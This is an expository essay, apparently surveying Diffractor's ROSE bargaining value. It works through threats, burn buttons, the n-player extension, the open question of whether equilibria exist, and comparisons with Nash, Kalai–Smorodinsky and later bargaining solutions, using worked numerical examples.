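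His example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which you and another player get 12 each if you both cooperate throughout and 8 each if you never do. You should refuse a deal that gives you 9 and the other player 14. But if the other player honestly believes that 11 for you and 13 for them is fair, you could settle for 10 and 11. You both get less than the 12 you consider fair, so nobody has a reason to adopt a self-serving idea of fairness when dealing with you.

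*Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes a later version of the rule for the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split \$10 with you and you both get nothing if you refuse. If the proposer asks for \$6, you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than the \$5 a fair offer would bring, and you still expect about \$3.33.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's original post suggested a simple way for two people to apply the rule to each other. Each decides what would be fair for the other to get, and the other gets exactly that.

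Diffractor derives the ROSE value in a similar way. In the hot-dog game, Alice regards the order in which she has the initiative as fair. That order gives Bob 50, so she won't let him have more. Bob thinks the same about his own order, which gives Alice 150. They therefore start from 50 for Bob and 150 for Alice, which is 50 short of the best total. Splitting the difference equally brings them to 75 and 175. (In some games, both players would rather let the other go first. Each then regards that order as fair, and the formula still gives the right answer.)

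Other commenters found a weakness in the simple version of Yudkowsky's rule. Your idea of what is fair for the other person affects only their payoff, so you could lower it out of spite, or threaten to, without reducing your own payoff. Under ROSE the limits come from the payoffs of the game, so a player can't just announce a lower limit, but they might be able to change the game.

### Which threats still pay

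Suppose Bob gets the 1,000-point button from the earlier hot-dog example. This is an unconditional threat, because the button works just as well whatever Alice does. If Bob has the initiative and goes to the beach, pressing it lowers the best total from 200 to −800 and the most that Alice could get for herself from 100 to −900. His extractable surplus, the difference between the two, is still 100. If Alice has the initiative, pressing the button brings Bob no benefit, so she doesn't have to give him more than before. The division stays at 75 and 175.

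If Bob enjoyed pressing the button as much as gaining 1 point, he would get 76 and Alice would get 174. She would compensate him for the pleasure he gave up, but she wouldn't give him anything for the harm she avoided.

Diffractor proved that costless burn buttons never affect the ROSE value, and explained to a commenter that this holds for buttons of any finite strength, even if one player's buttons are much stronger than the other's.

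But the proof works only if the threat is unconditional. A conditional threat is the power to destroy another player's utility only if that player makes certain choices. Suppose in the X/Y game, Alice can set a trap that destroys 1,000 points of Bob's utility if he chooses X and does nothing if he chooses Y.

| X/Y game | CoCo value (Alice, Bob) | ROSE value (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| No threats | (0.5, 10.5) | (1, 10) |
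| Bob can burn 100 of Alice's utility whatever she does | (−49.5, 60.5) | (1, 10) |
| Alice can burn 1,000 of Bob's utility only if he picks X | (6, 5) | (3.5, 7.5) |

With the trap, if Alice has the initiative, Bob can get at most 5 for himself, from Y. The best total is still 11, so her extractable surplus rises from 1 to 6. If Bob has the initiative, he can commit to X. Alice then wouldn't benefit from setting the trap, so he can still extract 10. Alice gets 6 when she has the initiative and 1 when Bob does, which averages 3.5.

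So the trap is worth 2.5 points to Alice under ROSE and would be worth 5.5 under the CoCo value, even though setting it off would never benefit her directly. Under both rules, Alice gains half a point for each point the trap can burn, up to a limit. Her gain under ROSE stops growing once the trap burns 5 points, because X is then no better for Bob than Y, while under the CoCo value it keeps growing until the trap burns 11.

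Players can gain only so much this way, because a player's extractable surplus can't exceed that player's own best payoff, which is 6 for Alice and 10 for Bob. The trap brings Alice to her limit and Bob was already at his, so neither can change the division further by inventing more ways to destroy utility. Diffractor describes the end of such an arms race as roughly a coin flip between the two players' favourite outcomes. The ROSE value is much better in this respect than the CoCo value, which sets no limit on what a player can gain from unconditional threats, but it still gives players a reason to acquire weapons they would otherwise have no use for.

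### The baker and the gold

One commenter pointed out that ROSE seems to treat shopkeepers badly. Bob has baked some bread and can either give it to Alice or bin it. Neither choice earns him anything, so she needs to pay him only a cent, however much she wants the bread. The commenter suggested that Bob phone her before baking. If the ingredients cost \$1, she would have to promise \$1.01. If there were only a 50% chance that she would want the bread, she could promise either \$1.01 regardless or \$2.02 only if she wanted it.

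This stops Bob from losing money, but he still makes a profit of only a cent, which doesn't explain how a baker could make a living. His profit is so small because the example leaves out his ability to name a price. Suppose the bread is worth \$4 to Alice and the sale goes ahead only if both name the same price. Each can now commit to the price that is best for them, so ROSE splits the gain equally and Alice pays \$2. But Bob is then withholding the bread unless Alice pays, which is a conditional threat. Making ROSE ignore all conditional threats would therefore also take away an ordinary seller's bargaining power.

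Another commenter doubted that we should want more resistance to threats than ROSE already has. If someone finds an action that would make them \$10 better off, it seems reasonable to pay them \$10 not to take it. The commenter also imagined a burglar who could steal some gold and an owner who could make stealing much less attractive by defending it. The defence is a conditional threat, but it would be absurd for the burglar to ignore it. If the burglar could make better use of the gold, then under ROSE the owner would hand it over for as much as the owner could have made from it, and the commenter was happy with that.

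The point about the \$10 seems right about incentives. Someone who gets \$10 for giving up a \$10 opportunity gains nothing from the bargaining itself, so they have no extra reason to look for harmful opportunities. But the point doesn't justify the payment for Alice's trap, since she gives up nothing by leaving it unset.

The burglary example is harder to resolve. If X means that Bob steals from Alice, her trap is a burglar alarm, and we would probably want it to count in full. If X means that Bob stays at home, her trap is extortion. The payoffs could be the same in both cases, so a rule based only on payoffs can't distinguish them. We would need to know what each player is entitled to, but Diffractor wanted a rule that even aliens with no human idea of fairness might accept.

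Diffractor kept looking for a rule that resists conditional threats. In a comment on the fourth post, Diffractor announced a candidate, then added that it had the same weakness. Diffractor wrote that a second candidate felt "a lot less hacky" and provably avoided the problem, but still needed a lot of work. The comment doesn't give a formula for either candidate. Diffractor's later LessWrong posts are about other subjects, including robust optimisation and updateless decision theory, and the second candidate appears to be unpublished as of December 2026.

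## ROSE with more players, and without money

Diffractor first extended ROSE to larger groups the same way as the CoCo value, by working out what each coalition gets against everyone else and putting those amounts into the Shapley formula. This version keeps almost every property Diffractor wanted, but it can give a player less than its maximin value. That disqualifies it, because such a player would do better by refusing to take part.

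### The bomb in the group house

Diffractor's counterexample is a group house containing a bomb that explodes unless someone puts a dollar in it. The bomb counts as a player, which gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose two housemates get 100 each if the bomb doesn't explode and 0 if it does. Only the bomb has a choice, and it can guarantee itself 0 by exploding. The highest total payoff is 199, which the players get if the bomb doesn't explode.

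| Coalition | Value when it plays two-player ROSE against the rest |
|---|---|
| The bomb | 0 |
| One housemate | 100 |
| One housemate and the bomb | 99 |
| Both housemates | 199 |
| Everyone | 199 |

The Shapley formula has players arrive in random order. The bomb adds nothing if it comes first or last, and lowers the coalition's value from 100 to 99 if it comes second, so its average contribution, and therefore its share, is −1/3. With $h$ housemates, it lowers the value by 1 in every position except the first and last, so its share is $-(h-1)/(h+1)$, which is close to −1 in a large house.

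The problem comes from the second row, where a housemate acting alone faces a team made up of the bomb and the other housemate. That team gets 99 if the bomb stays quiet and 0 if it explodes, so it keeps the bomb quiet without being paid. If the bomb changes sides, its new team loses the dollar instead, so neither housemate wants the bomb as a teammate. The formula doesn't account for whether the bomb would go along with its team's plan, and the bomb would explode if offered −1/3.

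### Ranking all the players

To fix this, Diffractor drops fixed coalition values and ranks all the players by initiative, as in the two-player game. Each player commits in turn, expecting the later ones to act in their own interest.

Let $V(a{:}b)$ be the most that the players ranked $a$ to $b$ can keep between them, given what the players ranked before $b$ have committed to. We work backwards from the last player, $n$, who simply picks the best strategy for the group:

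$$V(a{:}n)=\max_{s_n}\mathbb{E}[U_a+\dots+U_n]$$

For any earlier player $b$,

$$V(a{:}b)=\max_{s_b}\bigl[V(a{:}b{+}1)-V(b{+}1{:}b{+}1)\bigr]$$

The group recruits the next player and gives that player what it could have got by itself. Player $b$'s payoff is the amount it adds, which is the most that players 1 to $b$ can keep minus the most that players 1 to $b-1$ can keep. Each maximum is taken over the earlier players' strategies. A player's ROSE value is its average payoff over all orderings.

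With three players, two quantities are enough. Both depend on player 1's strategy $s_1$:

$$P=\max_{s_2}\bigl[\max_{s_3}(U_1+U_2+U_3)-\max_{s_3}U_3\bigr]$$

$$Q=\max_{s_2}\bigl[\max_{s_3}(U_2+U_3)-\max_{s_3}U_3\bigr]$$

$P$ is what players 1 and 2 can keep together after paying player 3 to cooperate. $Q$ is what player 2 could keep by dealing with player 3 alone, so player 1 must pay player 2 that much. If $M$ is the best total in the game, the payoffs are:

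- Player 1: $\max_{s_1}(P-Q)$
- Player 2: $\max_{s_1}P-\max_{s_1}(P-Q)$
- Player 3: $M-\max_{s_1}P$

Player 1 extracts as much as it can. Player 2 promises player 1 that amount in return for playing the strategy that is best for the two of them, and keeps the difference. Player 3 makes the same kind of offer to the pair.

| Order in the bomb game | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb, housemate, housemate | 0 | 99 | 100 |
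| Housemate, bomb, housemate | 99 | 0 | 100 |
| Housemate, housemate, bomb | 100 | 99 | 0 |

The bomb now gets 0 in every order, and each housemate averages 99.5. In the middle row, the first housemate can no longer rely on the other one to keep the bomb from exploding. The bomb could get 0 by exploding, so the first housemate has to pay it 1.

Diffractor found these formulas partly by trial and error. The first attempt at the four-player version was wrong, and Diffractor noticed only because adding a player with no choices and no payoffs changed what the others got.

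### Which properties survive

Diffractor states proofs that the n-player ROSE value has these properties:

- Pareto optimality. The payoffs add up to the best total.
- Linearity. If the same people play two unrelated games, each person's value is the sum of their values in the two games, and multiplying all the payoffs by a positive number multiplies the values by it too.
- Symmetry. Interchangeable players get the same value, although their payoffs can differ within a single ordering.
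- Lipschitz continuity. If no payoff changes by more than $\varepsilon$, no value changes by more than $c\varepsilon$, where $c$ depends only on the number of players.
- Resistance to unconditional threats. Costless buttons that burn utility change nothing.
- A floor and a ceiling. Each player gets at least its maximin value and at most its own best payoff in the game.

The proof of the ceiling requires the early players to randomise independently. Diffractor couldn't prove it for players who coordinate their randomising.

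Some properties no longer hold. We can't work out a coalition's value from a two-player game. Extra moves can hurt a player on average, as having a steering wheel does in Chicken, though never when that player ranks first.

Diffractor didn't try to prove payoff dominance, the Kalais' axiom that a player whose payoff is higher in every outcome doesn't get the lower value. It does hold for two players. Suppose Alice's payoff is higher than Bob's in every outcome. If she has the initiative, she can play her part in Bob's favourite outcome. Bob's best reply gives him his maximum, so she can extract at least her own payoff in that outcome. That payoff is higher than Bob's maximum, which is the most he can ever extract.

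The axiom fails with three players. Suppose only Bob has a choice. One move gives Alice 11, Bob 10 and Carol nothing, and the other gives Alice 1, Bob 0 and Carol 100. Alice gets one point more than Bob either way, but the ROSE value gives her 6 and him 10, because Carol needs Bob's cooperation in every ordering, while Alice can claim compensation for her loss only in some. This result seems reasonable and agrees with Kohlberg and Neyman's view that the axiom doesn't suit larger groups.

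### The gap in the existence proof

Diffractor does without payments by using the imaginary currency from the CoCo equilibrium. A frontier point is a ROSE equilibrium if the ROSE value, computed in coins using that point's importance weights, converts back to the same point. Diffractor proved that equilibria of this kind exist for any rule that meets six conditions, of which ROSE meets five.

The sixth concerns players whose weight is close to zero. Converting coins back into utility means dividing by the weight. If such a player still receives a definite number of coins, the division gives a higher utility than any outcome could provide, so the proof can rule out those weights. To make sure the player earns some coins, the proof first alters the game slightly so that everyone can give the others tiny benefits, which makes even a player whose own payoff counts for nothing useful to the others.

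Unlike the CoCo value, which pays players for being useful, the ROSE value gives them only enough to get their cooperation. If a player's best payoff is 50 and its weight is $a$, the ceiling limits it to $50a$ coins, which convert back to a payoff of at most 50 however small $a$ is. The proof therefore can't rule out weights near zero. Diffractor hoped to repair the proof and gives no example of a game without a ROSE equilibrium, but whether every game has one is an open question.

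### Measuring from the best outcome

Two-player bargaining games, in which either player can veto a deal, don't have this problem. Let $m_i$ be the most that player $i$ can get without making the other walk away. If Alice has the initiative, she proposes her favourite deal that Bob would accept, so she can extract $a_1m_1$ coins. Bob can extract $a_2m_2$. Putting these into the two-player formula gives the condition for a ROSE point:

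$$a_1(m_1-x_1)=a_2(m_2-x_2)$$

This condition makes the players' shortfalls from their best payoffs equal in coins, whereas Nash's makes their gains over the disagreement point equal. At least one point always satisfies this condition. Bob has the larger shortfall near Alice's favourite end of the frontier, and Alice has the larger one near Bob's, so the two must be equal somewhere in between.

The weighted shortfalls can be equal at more than one point, though. On the frontier that runs in straight lines from (0, 1) through (0.8, 0.6) to (1, 0), both players' best payoff is 1. With positive weights, there are three ROSE points: (0.5, 0.75), (0.8, 0.6) and (5/6, 0.5). At the first, the shortfalls are 0.5 and 0.25 and the weights are 1 and 2, so each shortfall is worth half a coin. The Nash solution is unique because curves of constant product of gains bend away from the frontier, so the highest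 one that reaches it touches it only once. Curves of constant product of shortfalls bend the same way as the frontier and can touch it several times.

The disagreement point affects the result only through $m_1$ and $m_2$. Suppose Bob's payoff without a deal falls from 0 to −100. Alice's best possible payoff is still 1, so the ROSE points don't move. Nash's rule, however, now gives Alice her favourite outcome, (1, 0), and Kalai–Smorodinsky gives her 0.99. Diffractor advises that if you have settled on an acceptable deal and then learn that disagreeing means being eaten by sharks, you shouldn't change the deal unless your old fallback limited the other side's demands.

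A better fallback can change the outcome. If Bob could get 0.3 without a deal, Alice couldn't ask for more than 0.9, and the only ROSE point would be (0.45, 0.775).

### At least as good as a coin flip

The random-dictator point is the players' expected payoffs if a coin toss decides which of them gets their favourite outcome among those the other wouldn't walk away from. Every ROSE point is at least as good for both players. To see this, draw the line that touches the frontier at the ROSE point and has the slope given by the weights. Extend it in each direction until the player who gains in that direction reaches their best payoff. The shortfalls are equal in coins, so the ROSE point is halfway between the two ends. The frontier never rises above this line, so the players' favourite outcomes lie on or below it, and the point halfway between them can't be better for either player than the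 ROSE point.

The coin flip also gives nobody a reason to lie about their favourite outcome. By contrast, *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) studies bargainers who choose what utility functions to report to a rule such as Nash's or Kalai–Smorodinsky's.

The Nash solution can be worse than the coin flip for one of the players. On a straight frontier from (0, 1) to (1, 0.9), with a disagreement point of (0, 0), the Nash solution is (1, 0.9). The coin flip gives (0.5, 0.95), which is also the only ROSE point. Nash's answer may look better, but only because Bob's fallback is so bad that giving up a tenth of his payoff seems a small sacrifice. If he could get 0.9 without a deal, the Nash solution would be (0.5, 0.95) too.

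This seems to conflict with Rachmilevitch (2014), who writes in *Randomized dictatorship and the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution* that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both do better than a randomly chosen dictator. Rachmilevitch and Diffractor assume different payoffs for the loser of the toss. The usual test, midpoint domination, comes from Sobel's paper and requires each player to get at least halfway from the disagreement point to their best payoff, as if the loser got only their disagreement payoff. In the example, that minimum is only (0.5, 0.5). Diffractor counts what the loser gets from the winner's favourite outcome, which is 0.9 when the loser is Bob. Karos and Rachmilevitch (2025), in *Axiomatic bargaining theory*, list midpoint domination among five "classical and uncontroversial axioms", but Diffractor's stronger test excludes both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky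 solutions.

### Gains or sacrifices?

Whether to measure from the worst outcome or the best can matter a lot in practice. In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff describes negotiating with a company 2,000 times the size of his own over how to split \$5 million in savings. The larger company asked for 80%, because it needed more money to get the same benefit. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little to the larger company, it could easily give up 80%.

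In his simplified example, Abe and Bea divide a serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it, and Abe wants only two thirds. Nash's rule gives them half each. If we instead apply Nash's axioms to what each person gives up, Abe gets a third and Bea gets two thirds, which is also the only ROSE point.

Nalebuff rejects both answers. The first gives Abe credit for giving up broccoli he never wanted. The second relies on comparing the real problem with a larger, symmetric one that includes deals Abe would veto. Nalebuff therefore allows such comparisons only when both players' best payoffs stay the same and nobody would veto any of the deals. He shows that a solution must lie between Kalai–Smorodinsky's and the point that maximises the sum of the players' utilities on 0-to-1 scales. This range gives Abe at least 0.4 of a serving, which excludes the ROSE point.

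But ROSE points do satisfy Nalebuff's restricted version of independence of irrelevant alternatives. If we remove options without changing either player's best payoff, any ROSE point that remains available is still a ROSE point. The conflict is with Nalebuff's requirement that a symmetric problem have only an equal solution. A symmetric frontier with corners at (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0) has ROSE points at (0.5, 0.67), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.67, 0.5), and only the middle one gives the players equal payoffs. So even when the players are in identical positions, the ROSE condition doesn't determine which of the three they should choose.

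### The price of a widget

The ROSE value also depends on how we describe the game. Suppose a widget is worth \$5 to its owner and \$13 to a buyer. If the sale goes through only when both name the same price, they split the gain equally, as the baker and Alice did, and the price is \$9. If the seller chooses whether to keep the widget or hand it over, the game has one actor, and the buyer pays \$5.01. The CoCo value gives \$9 under both descriptions.

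Diffractor proved that letting players pay each other as a move within the game doesn't change the ROSE value. Naming a price does change it, because it is also a threat to block the sale at any other price.

The disagreement point also matters again when proposals can include payments, because the most the buyer or seller can ask for depends directly on when the other would walk away. If the widget became worthless to its owner, the price would fall from \$9 to \$6.50, just as under Nash's rule. A worse fallback leaves the ROSE value unchanged only when something other than the fallback limits what the players can ask for.

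Curello and Jindani (2025) consider such a case in *A monotone solution to the problem of bargaining with transfers*. Two housemates are choosing rooms. Room A is worth 6 to the first and 4 to the second, and room B is worth 2 to each. Curello and Jindani's solution splits the best total so that the players' payoffs differ by the same amount as their best payoffs. Here the best total is 8 and the best payoffs are 6 and 4, so the first housemate gets 5 and the second gets 3. The first takes room A and pays the other 1. The ROSE value is the same if both must agree on the rooms, neither would walk away, and their proposals don't include payments. Under those conditions, the two rules also give the same result for larger groups.

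Curello and Jindani prove that only their rule satisfies six axioms. The new axiom is that raising a player's payoff in one of the options, even at other players' expense, never makes that player worse off. This gives ROSE an axiomatic basis in games where everyone has a veto. The proof doesn't help to decide whether a real sale is such a game.

### Arguing over which ROSE point to use

A commenter asked what should happen if Alice wants one ROSE point and Bob wants another. Diffractor suggested treating the choice of point as a new bargaining game. Each player could first promise the other at least the payoff from the other's least favourite ROSE point, and these payoffs would become the new disagreement point. The players would then find the new game's ROSE points and, if there were several, repeat the process.

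On the three-corner frontier, one repetition is enough to leave a single ROSE point. Each player's worst ROSE payoff is 0.5, so the new disagreement point is (0.5, 0.5). Alice can then ask for at most 5/6 and Bob for at most 0.75, and the only ROSE point is (2/3, 2/3). On the symmetric frontier, there are still three ROSE points after every round, but each round divides the distance between the outer two and (0.6, 0.6) by six.

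With two players, this works. A reviewer worried that all the original points might still be ROSE points in the new game, but the outermost ones can't be. Each gives one player the most they can now ask for and the other less than their own maximum, so the shortfalls aren't equal. The process also converges, because the coin-flip guarantee means that every new ROSE point gives Alice at least the midpoint of the disputed range. The range therefore shrinks by at least half in each round, and the same is true for Bob.

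Another commenter pointed out that the players might never reach the frontier, and that one obstinate player could threaten to destroy everything over the last tiny slice. Diffractor replied that the players could stop after ten rounds and lose almost nothing, and that you can refuse to let a player gain from obstinacy. But the halving argument assumes that both players keep their promises from earlier rounds. Someone willing to wreck the deal could break those promises too, and the ROSE condition gives the other player no way to enforce them.

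Diffractor didn't know whether ROSE points still beat the coin flip in larger groups, or how to stop several opponents at once from gaining by making unfair demands. Harsanyi, who had also proposed extra rounds of bargaining, thought a large group might stay at one equilibrium simply because finding another nearby would take too much computation.
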